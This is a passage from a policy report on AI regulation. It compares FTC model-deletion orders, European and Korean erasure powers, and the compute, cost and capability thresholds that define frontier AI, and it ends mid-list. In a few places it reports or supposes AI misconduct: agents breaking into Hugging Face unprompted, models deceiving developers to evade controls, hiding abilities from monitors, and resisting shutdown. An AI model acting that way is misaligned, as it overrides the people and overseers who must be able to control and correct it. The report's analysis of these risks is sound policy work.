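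Lee points out that the models derived from those data might not include the one that made the false matches. A supplier that had never trained on Rite Aid's pictures could keep its model and sell it to another shop. The five-year ban did more to protect Rite Aid's customers, because it also covered other suppliers' systems.

### The OkCupid settlement and the FTC's present policy

In September 2014 the head of Clarifai, an AI company, emailed one of the founders of the dating site OkCupid to ask for user photos. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid's owner, Humor Rainbow, gave Clarifai nearly three million photos and the users' demographic and location data, which OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow. Clarifai paid nothing and signed no formal agreement, and Humor Rainbow did not limit how Clarifai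 could use the data. The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and its parent company, Match, spent years concealing the transfer.

These facts resemble Everalbum's, but the remedy was much weaker. The FTC filed its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) for a Texas federal court's approval on 30 March. The order forbids OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices and requires them to keep records and report on their compliance. It does not require anyone to delete photos or models, and Clarifai is not a party to it. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the order also lacks the continuing compliance programme found in many earlier privacy orders. Douglas Farrar, a former FTC official quoted in The New Republic's *Trump's FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case*, objected that Clarifai still had the images and the models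 trained on them.

Clarifai says it deleted them anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that the company certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. These assurances are not equivalent to Everalbum's sworn statements, because the certificate as Reuters describes it covers the data, while the assurance about models went to Trahan's office. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. It received the photos in 2014, so it may have benefited from them for more than a decade.

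The FTC now seems reluctant to order companies to delete models. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, also report that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require any deletion either. Meador said a remedy must solve the problem. Deleting Clarifai's models would arguably have done so, since they were what remained of the unlawful transfer. However, the FTC had not accused Clarifai of breaking the law, which would have made a deletion order harder to obtain.

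In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency accordingly set aside a 2024 order in December 2025 that had barred Rytr, which sold an AI writing service, from offering a tool for generating customer reviews. Christopher Mufarrige (2026), director of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, defended the reversal in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, saying that the possibility of misuse is not enough to condemn a technology. That reasoning applies less to the older deletion orders, because most of them rest on companies' own conduct towards their users. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, also finds that the agency still pursues deception.

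### Erasure orders in Europe and South Korea

Article 58 of the GDPR explicitly lets European data-protection authorities order a company to erase personal data, bring its processing into line with the law, or stop processing temporarily or permanently. They can do this without a complaint from the person concerned. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in March 2024, when it ruled that the Hungarian authority could order a Budapest district to erase unlawfully processed data even though residents had not asked for its erasure. The district had collected the data to distribute pandemic aid.

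An order to stop processing personal data can take a chatbot out of service without changing its weights. Italy's data-protection authority issued one against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and a way to object to training. It is less clear whether an erasure order can cover the weights, because the power to order erasure applies to personal data. Copyright law has a similar dispute over whether a model contains copies of works. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, which would mean that an erasure order could not cover the weights.

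The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, rejected that general rule in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. Ireland's regulator had requested the opinion after going to court over X's use of public posts to train Grok. The Board said authorities must examine each model individually. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it, directly or through prompts, is insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means of extraction that someone is reasonably likely to use.

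Under the opinion, if a company runs a model that it trained unlawfully and that still contains personal data, the authority must decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. If another company runs the model, that company should have checked appropriately whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the developer made the model genuinely anonymous before anyone used it, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not make that use unlawful. By contrast, the Everalbum wording requires a model built on unlawful data to be deleted, whether or not anyone can recover a face from it.

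Even so, the Board said authorities could respond to the unlawful training itself with fines, temporary limits on processing or erasure of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, an authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, if proportionate. The opinion is guidance on existing law, and national authorities must still justify each order. None of these authorities appears to have ordered the deletion of a large language model so far.

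South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered the destruction of a model in January 2025. It found that Kakao Pay, a mobile payment service, had sent data on about 40 million users to the Chinese payment company Alipay without their consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored how likely each user was to have too little money in their account, and supplied the scores to Apple for handling payments in its app store. Kakao Pay had sent data on all its users, although most did not use the service to pay Apple. The commission fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won, roughly $4 million, and ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. Unlike the OkCupid settlement, the order applied to the company that had received the data and built the model.

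### The legal basis for the FTC's orders

The FTC's power is less explicit than its European counterparts'. The FTC Act doesn't mention models or deletion in the provision for the agency's own orders or in section 13(b), which lets the agency ask federal courts for injunctions. The copyright statute, by contrast, names destruction as a remedy. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) does not let the agency recover money for consumers. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the FTC told the Senate that the ruling was correct and asked Congress to change the law.

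A company resisting deletion could argue that the same reasoning protects its model. The FTC's own commissioners have called deletion disgorgement, which means making a wrongdoer give up the gains of the wrong. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said that the Everalbum order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception", which sounds like taking back past profits in the form of software. In *The Deletion Remedy*, law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that the label is wrong. According to Margot Kaminski's 2025 review in the online journal Jotwell, he sees deletion as an order about future conduct that involves no payment, which would leave it within the FTC's power to seek injunctions. This argument is strongest when a model would go on causing harm, for example by exposing private information, and weaker when the model is harmless and the only objection is to how the company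 built it.

No court appears to have decided whether the FTC can order a company to delete its models, because companies have hardly ever fought these orders. Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself, and the later orders were settlements. Gesser and colleagues note that the FTC can often obtain terms by agreement that it might not get from a judge, and that its injunctions may lawfully cover more than the original misconduct to prevent new violations. A developer facing the loss of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would have far more reason to spend years in court than Everalbum, which could replace its models.

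Kaminski suggests that FTC commissioners may have promoted deletion as a substitute for the financial remedies they lost in AMG. This may help explain why the agency used deletion more often afterwards, but it cannot explain why the agency began using it, since the FTC had announced the Everalbum terms three months before the Supreme Court ruled.

### Whether deletion fits the wrong

Defenders of deletion mostly argue that fines are too small. Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser who is now president of the Signal Foundation, told CyberScoop that large technology companies hardly notice a $5 million penalty because they make their money from data and models. Ben Winters, then at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, added that the threat of deletion forces companies to record which data went into which model. A company without such records cannot show that a model was built without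 unlawful data, and may have to delete more as a result. Deletion also spares regulators from putting a price on a loss of privacy, which American courts find difficult.

There is little evidence so far that the threat works. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt, Rite Aid was in bankruptcy proceedings when it settled, and Everalbum had already closed its app. The known targets were specialised systems, such as face recognition, a children's diet app and a payment score. The Everalbum order does not give the number, size or cost of the models it covered. Such models can be valuable to their owners, but losing one is less serious than losing a general-purpose model on which a company's whole business depends.

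Wilf-Townsend's main criticism concerns those larger models. The FTC's wording amounts to a rule of "no bad bytes", under which the whole model must be deleted if any of its training data was unlawful. Suppose a developer trains a language model on a trillion words and had no right to use a million of them. Under the Everalbum definition, the developer would have to delete the model because of a millionth of its training data, and users would lose access to it. Wilf-Townsend would first ask how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. Even if little of it does, deletion could still be justified after weighing the developer's culpability, the hardship on each side and the alternatives. These include filters, further training and machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model.

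In Jotwell, Kaminski objects that this test would bring back the valuation problem that makes deletion attractive. The test could also let a developer keep a model built largely on unlawful data. If the developer took a small amount from each of millions of people, it could answer each of them that their share added almost nothing. To prevent this, the test would have to count all the unlawful data together, which a regulator is better placed to do than a single claimant. With that change, Wilf-Townsend's test seems to suit general-purpose models better than the Everalbum rule, which made sense for a face-recognition model trained in large part on the misused photos.

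Lee argues that the FTC has been using one name for two remedies. The first removes a model because of how a company built it, to deny the company its unlawful gain. The second removes a model because its use harms people, like the recall of a dangerous product, and doesn't require any fault in the training. Lee finds that both often fail to achieve their purpose because different companies supply the data, train the model and use it. Deletion may then have little effect on the wrongdoer while hurting businesses that built on the model in good faith.

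The OkCupid case partly supports this criticism. OkCupid broke its promise to its users, but Clarifai lost the models, even though the FTC had not accused it of anything. However, Clarifai had asked for the photos and used them for its own products, so leaving the models alone would have let it keep the benefit of the deception. A customer that had unknowingly built a harmless service on one of those models would have a much better claim to protection.

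For harmful uses, Lee prefers the graduated approach of product recalls, in which a regulator can begin with warnings or repairs and go as far as stopping sales. Part of the Rite Aid order works this way. If the company adopts another automated biometric system that the ban does not cover, it must test the system, watch for harm to customers, and stop using it if it cannot control the risks.

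## Where the law divides ordinary from advanced AI

The FTC could order Everalbum to delete its models, and the Amsterdam court could restrict Grok, without first deciding how powerful either AI was. But an authority must establish that a model belongs in the stricter class before applying rules reserved for advanced AI. Even then, the classification alone does not authorize anyone to stop the model. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping an AI in only seven.

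### Classes based on use

Some laws classify AI by its purpose instead of by how advanced it is. Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose falls in a listed area such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking or policing. A system in a listed area is exempt if its supplier can show that it poses no significant risk, for example, because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but systems that profile people cannot be exempt. The Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, however small the model inside them.

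A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk, while a model that took enormous computing power to train is not high-risk if people use it only to write stories. A California Assembly committee paper similarly distinguishes frontier models from automated decision systems, which are relatively simple tools that make predictions for a narrow purpose. According to the paper, these tools can automate discrimination when their historical data reflect it. That risk has little to do with computing power. The applicant-ranking program is ordinary AI, but if a recruiter built such a program on an advanced model, both sets of rules would apply.

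### Training computation

Legislators have mostly defined advanced AI by how much computation its training took, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

The EU AI Act uses this total to help identify its stricter class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

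A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. When it does so, it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation.

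California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves less to judgment. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes operations used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward). The developer cannot rebut the classification, and no official can add a model below the threshold. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must have had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

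New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required more than $100 million in computing costs as well as 10^26 operations. After amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, the Act largely follows California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue test. South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, leaves the computing threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. A system must also meet the decree's criteria for how advanced its technology is and how serious its risks are. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a pending US Senate bill from Josh Hawley that would also define advanced AI by the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

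### Computing costs and revenue

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu introduced and Congress has not passed, sets its threshold in dollars instead of FLOP. It would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing U.S. price of cloud computing, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. That price would apply even to a company that owns its chips and has lower internal costs.

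The bill's duties would apply only to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Anyone who operates a system or makes it available only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

California also uses a $500 million threshold, but it counts all of a developer's revenue. A company that earns billions from advertising and little from AI would pass California's revenue test but could fall outside the bill. A company whose most powerful model is still in internal testing could apparently fall outside the bill too, because it has not offered that model to anyone or earned anything from it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing at the time. The bill also seems not to cover a developer that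 only publishes its weights for others to download, since a download is not much like a hosted service.

It is unclear whether "developed utilizing" covers the many experiments that developers run before the final training run. These can use a large part of the computing budget, so if they count, a model whose final run cost $50 million could easily pass $100 million.

### Capabilities

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14,409), defines "covered frontier models" by their ability to attack and defend computer systems. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of this ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still under development,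 and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Under this test, a small model could qualify if it were very good at finding security flaws, while a model dangerous only in biology would not. Outsiders cannot check the threshold because the tests are classified. Developers may see the assessments only where the government considers it appropriate.

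The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses much broader terms. According to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill defines a superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

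The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first part before introducing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from earlier that month, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across "most domains". Current models already match people at a broad range of tasks, including much programming and translation, but it is harder to argue that they exceed people in most domains. Even the later wording does not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist.

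The bill would also ban systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and a system with any one of them would be banned. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

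Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this list would outlaw the models that leading developers have today. Its best evidence is the press release in which the sponsors say that AI models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The magazine also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could argue about whether a doubling is "great" acceleration, but Reason notes that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

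The charge is convincing for the precursor list. Any capable chatbot can write a deceptive message on request, and an agent that edits its own instructions arguably modifies its own functions. A court could read the terms more narrowly, for example by requiring a system to automate the whole research process instead of some tasks within it. But the bill may cover existing models intentionally. Casar said in the press release that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as AI developing new AI in place of humans. He also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Both statements can be true if the ban covers only the most capable models, but the bill does not specify how capable an existing model must be for the ban to apply.

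A narrower capability test might avoid some of this. In late September, Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for at least a temporary ban on AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. The words "without human input" exclude a coding assistant that an engineer supervises, though developers and regulators could still disagree about how much supervision is enough. In November, Casar also called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. He pointed to the existing bill for how such a ban would work, but that bill uses the term once and does not define it.

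### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and the active ones are those the model uses to process each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and token: two to compute the model's prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore

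6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour, the training takes 9 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 25 million chip-hours, and costs $50 million. These assumptions are slightly generous but realistic. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and about 31 million chip-hours for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters. At the same price, that training would cost about $62 million.

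| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Test for the stricter class | Result for the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation | Inside, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations | Outside |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | 10^26 FLOP and further criteria | Outside |
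| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations, as amended | Outside |
| Executive Order 14,409 | In force, voluntary for developers | Classified tests of cyber capabilities | Depends on its test results |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | More than $100 million of computing | Outside |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Superintelligence, or one precursor characteristic | Depends on what it can do, and on how courts read the terms |

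Some of these results could easily change. The model would reach the $100 million line if chips cost $4 an hour or did half as much useful work. On the original assumptions, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP and 10^26 costs about $139 million, so a model trained with an amount of compute between the two would come under the federal bill without being a frontier model in California. Further training could also change the model's status in California, since another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring its total to the state's line of 10^26.

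### How the tests become outdated

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 FLOP with about 3.5 × 10^25 a year later. The second model would be just as capable, but it would be about the size of the example and fall outside California's class. The estimate ranges from five to fourteen months per halving, so this could take as little as seven months or as much as twenty-one. Progress may also have sped up since 2023. METR's finding about Anthropic's models suggests this, though it measures performance on tasks and not the computation needed to reach it.

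DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, competed with leading American models but took only about a third of the computation needed to trigger the EU presumption. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer advanced. The research group Epoch AI had counted over thirty models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. In Europe, the developer of an older model above the threshold can argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced. California has no such exception, but its threshold is high enough that this matters less for now.

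None of the computation tests counts what happens after training. A model can solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning or makes many attempts and picks the best. The example model uses about two operations per active parameter to process each token, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP. An answer of a thousand tokens takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP, and a chain of reasoning a million tokens long takes a thousand times as much. The user may get a much better answer, but the model's legal class stays the same. Legislators could not easily fix this by adding the computation used to run the model to the total, because that amount depends on what each user asks for.

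Distillation creates a larger gap. Suppose the example model generates a trillion tokens of training text, using 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and a developer trains a smaller model with 30 billion active parameters on that text, using another 1.8 × 10^23. The EU counts both amounts, but they total only about a tenth of its line because it does not count the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP that produced the first model. The smaller model would not match the larger one at everything, but it could acquire much of the larger one's skill in a particular area, possibly a dangerous one.

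The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 tried to deal with this by including models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. On the assumptions above, computing for the smaller model would cost only about $1.4 million. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold is more useful here, because the Commission can consider what a model does and how many people use it.

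The cost test has the same weaknesses, and it also depends on the price of computing. If the price of a chip-hour fell from $2 to $1, the $100 million line would rise from 7.2 × 10^25 to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP without any decision by Congress. A chip shortage would lower it. The bill does not specify whether the Secretary should use the price at the time of training or the price today, so a model could leave the class because computing became cheaper.

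Capability tests avoid most of these problems, since a small distilled model that can break into networks meets them just as a large one does. But a developer can calculate the planned FLOP before training starts, while it can only find out what the model can do afterwards. This is a problem for a ban on development like the one Sanders and Casar propose, because a developer could break it by training a model that turned out more capable than expected. Testers may also miss abilities that users later bring out with better prompts or tools.

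Most of these laws include a way to update the line. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure itself, through a delegated act that the European Parliament or the member states can block. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials the most freedom. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of the technology and companies covered within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering the burden on small businesses, the models' capabilities and how developers release the weights. The bill's $100 million and $500 million figures might therefore change within three months of enactment.

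## Why advanced AI is treated more strictly, and the objections

The thresholds go out of date, but legislators keep writing them because many agree that the most capable models need their own rules. LawAI's 2024 paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a separate category for these models as one of the few concrete proposals that industry and government could mostly agree on. The two agree much less on what the state should be able to do to a model in that category.

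### The case for a separate class

*California SB 53* (2025) is aimed at rare but very large disasters. Its opening findings list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, whether through malice or malfunction. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Rite Aid's face recognition wronged customers one at a time and falls far short of this definition.

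A model can also be dangerous because so many people depend on it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory paragraph in the EU AI Act, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and can include chain reactions that affect a whole city. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, add that a model can pose this kind of risk even if it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe itself. If businesses and government agencies everywhere use it, one successful attack on it could make their systems fail at the same time. But that dependence also makes a sudden shutdown more harmful.

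The best evidence for these fears concerns hacking, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even the Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation, calls the cybersecurity, biological and loss-of-control risks of frontier models "very much real". The evidence on biology is harder to apply to this class of AI. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Bernie Sanders's office points out that AI has created new viruses, and infers that it could help make weapons that kill tens of millions. In the best-known case, from 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used a specialised DNA model to design viruses that infect bacteria. SB 53 would not cover such a model, because it applies only to general-purpose ones.

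General-purpose models are also hard to regulate use by use. Legislators can list what might go wrong with a program that ranks job applicants, but they cannot foresee everything people will do with a model that writes software, gives medical advice and carries out tasks online. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. If a model learns during training to deceive people, every product built on it has the same problem. The customers who would have to comply with rules on use are poorly placed to notice, and the model may be deceiving them too.

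Developers do not fully know what a model can do when they finish training it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* accepts that a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer once it is on the market. A test before release therefore cannot settle whether a model is safe, and an authority may need to intervene later. The US government acted against Fable 5 three days after its public release, citing a way around the model's safeguards.

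Courts may be too slow for some of these harms. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, quotes supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act who expect advanced models to run cyberattacks "at machine speed" soon. The Amsterdam court took 30 days to restrict Grok, which is quick for a lawsuit but too slow to stop an attack that lasts a weekend. This is a good reason to decide in advance who may stop a model, but it does not show that a government department should have that power. Hugging Face's own security team, for example, stopped the intrusion at that company.

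Supervising advanced AI is relatively cheap because so few companies build it. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The aim stated in SB 53's findings is to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies", and the governor of New York described the RAISE Act as holding "the biggest developers accountable", according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. A computing threshold helps with this because, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains, computing is fairly easy to measure and a rule for the most expensive models automatically exempts small developers. Regulators can also watch who is buying large amounts of chips and energy. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the size of a training run used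 to give them a rough forecast of the model's abilities.

Finally, governments see advanced models as security assets. The Kill Switch bill would tell the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI for national security. A government that wants a model's abilities for itself, or wants to deny them to a rival, has good reason to keep the weights rather than destroy them. Under the bill, a company that received a shutdown order would have to preserve the weights. The Sanders and Casar bill would instead have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

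### Acting on a proven wrong and acting on risk

For ordinary AI, the law mostly reacts to something that has already happened, such as Everalbum's alleged deception, Kakao Pay's data sharing or Suno's copying of songs. An authority usually has to identify a wrong before it can take an ordinary AI system from its owner, although judges can grant injunctions before trial based on what is likely rather than proven, and the EU's requirements for high-risk systems apply before anyone is hurt.

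The case for treating advanced AI differently depends on what a mistake costs in each direction. Suppose that stopping an AI system for a month costs C, and that the system would do damage H in that month if the feared event occurred. Stopping it is worthwhile if the probability p of the event satisfies

p > C / H.

If a halt costs $50 million and the possible damage is $10 billion, a probability of damage above 0.5% is enough to justify the halt. For an applicant-ranking program, a halt might cost $100,000 and prevent at most $150,000 of harm, so the probability would have to exceed 67%, which is close to requiring proof. The weakness of this argument is that nobody can reliably tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 2%. An official who guesses too high will stop safe models, and a court will have little to check the guess against.

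American law in force does not go this far. California's SB 53 makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even if no one is injured, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the law gives the office no power to stop the model. Perez finds the same pattern across state AI laws, which impose duties to report, assess and disclose. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that does not comply.

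The AI Kill Switch Act, still a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make warning signs like California's grounds for shutdown. The Secretary could issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, so a prediction alone would not be enough. But covered incidents include a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, even if nobody is harmed. Aviation regulators act on similar evidence when they ground an aircraft for a cracked part before any crash.

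The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has one of its listed capacities, whether or not the system has ever used it. Reason magazine objects that this punishes people for what a system could do, and that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A company could therefore be guilty if it went ahead with training despite an obvious chance of creating a forbidden capacity, even if it didn't want to create one. The penalties reach 20 years in prison in some cases, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

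Acting on risk also requires that a working way to stop the system already exist. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and the method mattered little, but in an emergency the developer must be able to act at once. Lieu's office says that no law now requires developers of powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene. The bill would require them to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the whole system down. The Fable 5 order illustrates why the narrower controls matter, since Anthropic had no way to suspend only the users the order covered.

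### The comparison with nuclear material

Sanders's office compares the prison terms in his bill to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is also useful for seizure, because nuclear law has long sorted material into graded classes and allowed authorities to act before any harm occurs. The international convention on the physical protection of nuclear material requires holders of larger amounts to guard them more closely. It puts 2 kilograms or more of plutonium in its strictest category, between 500 grams and 2 kilograms in the next, and between 15 and 500 grams in the lowest.

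In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission take back nuclear material when it revokes a licence. If the Commission finds the matter extremely important to national security or public health and safety, it can take back the material, or enter and operate the facility, before the usual administrative procedures. It must pay compensation for using the facility.

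The comparison between advanced AI and plutonium fails mainly because plutonium is a physical substance. Inspectors can weigh it and find that a kilogram is missing, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Seizing plutonium also takes it out of use, but seizing one copy of the weights may not take the model out of use, because other copies may exist.

The nuclear categories also rest on physics. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same, while the computation needed to reach a given AI capability halves about every eight months. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to be capable of catastrophe. Legislators chose the figure to catch the next generation of models. Shutting down a popular model also interrupts the work of millions, whereas very few people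 need plutonium. AI chips fit the nuclear comparison better than weights do, since inspectors can count them and only a few companies make the best ones.

### Whether the law should follow harms, uses or developers

Some critics think this debate distracts from the harm AI already does. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* mentions the view that warnings of doom are hype for the industry, and that society should attend to AI's effects on a human scale. Regulators' orders so far give this some support, because they mostly concern face recognition, children's data and similar matters. Perez's study of AI incidents also found that when someone could have stopped an informational, economic or societal harm but did not, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional. Powers that apply only to advanced AI would leave much of that gap unfilled.

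However, a record of past incidents cannot include a catastrophe that has not happened yet, so it is weak evidence of how likely one is. Creating a stricter class for advanced AI also leaves the ordinary law in place, as the Amsterdam order against Grok shows. The objection is therefore a better argument for giving regulators more power over ordinary AI than for giving them less over advanced AI, though regulators with few technical staff may have to choose which kind to focus on.

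Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, prefers regulating conduct to a ban. If an AI system commits fraud, hacks a network or steals intellectual property, Raus thinks the government should enforce existing laws and amend them narrowly where they do not fit. This works well when a person uses AI to break the law, but badly for the incident at Hugging Face, which Raus cites, because nobody had told the agents to break in. Raus also suggests giving businesses good access to defensive AI, which would help potential victims but would not stop the attacking system.

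Rules on uses can also burden far more people than rules on a few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. The employer in their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted, but a larger employer would have had the same problem.

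Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer as a whole the subject of regulation, as American law does with many banks and insurers. Their sample text covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, or plans to. They argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model:

- A company might let a rival state steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.
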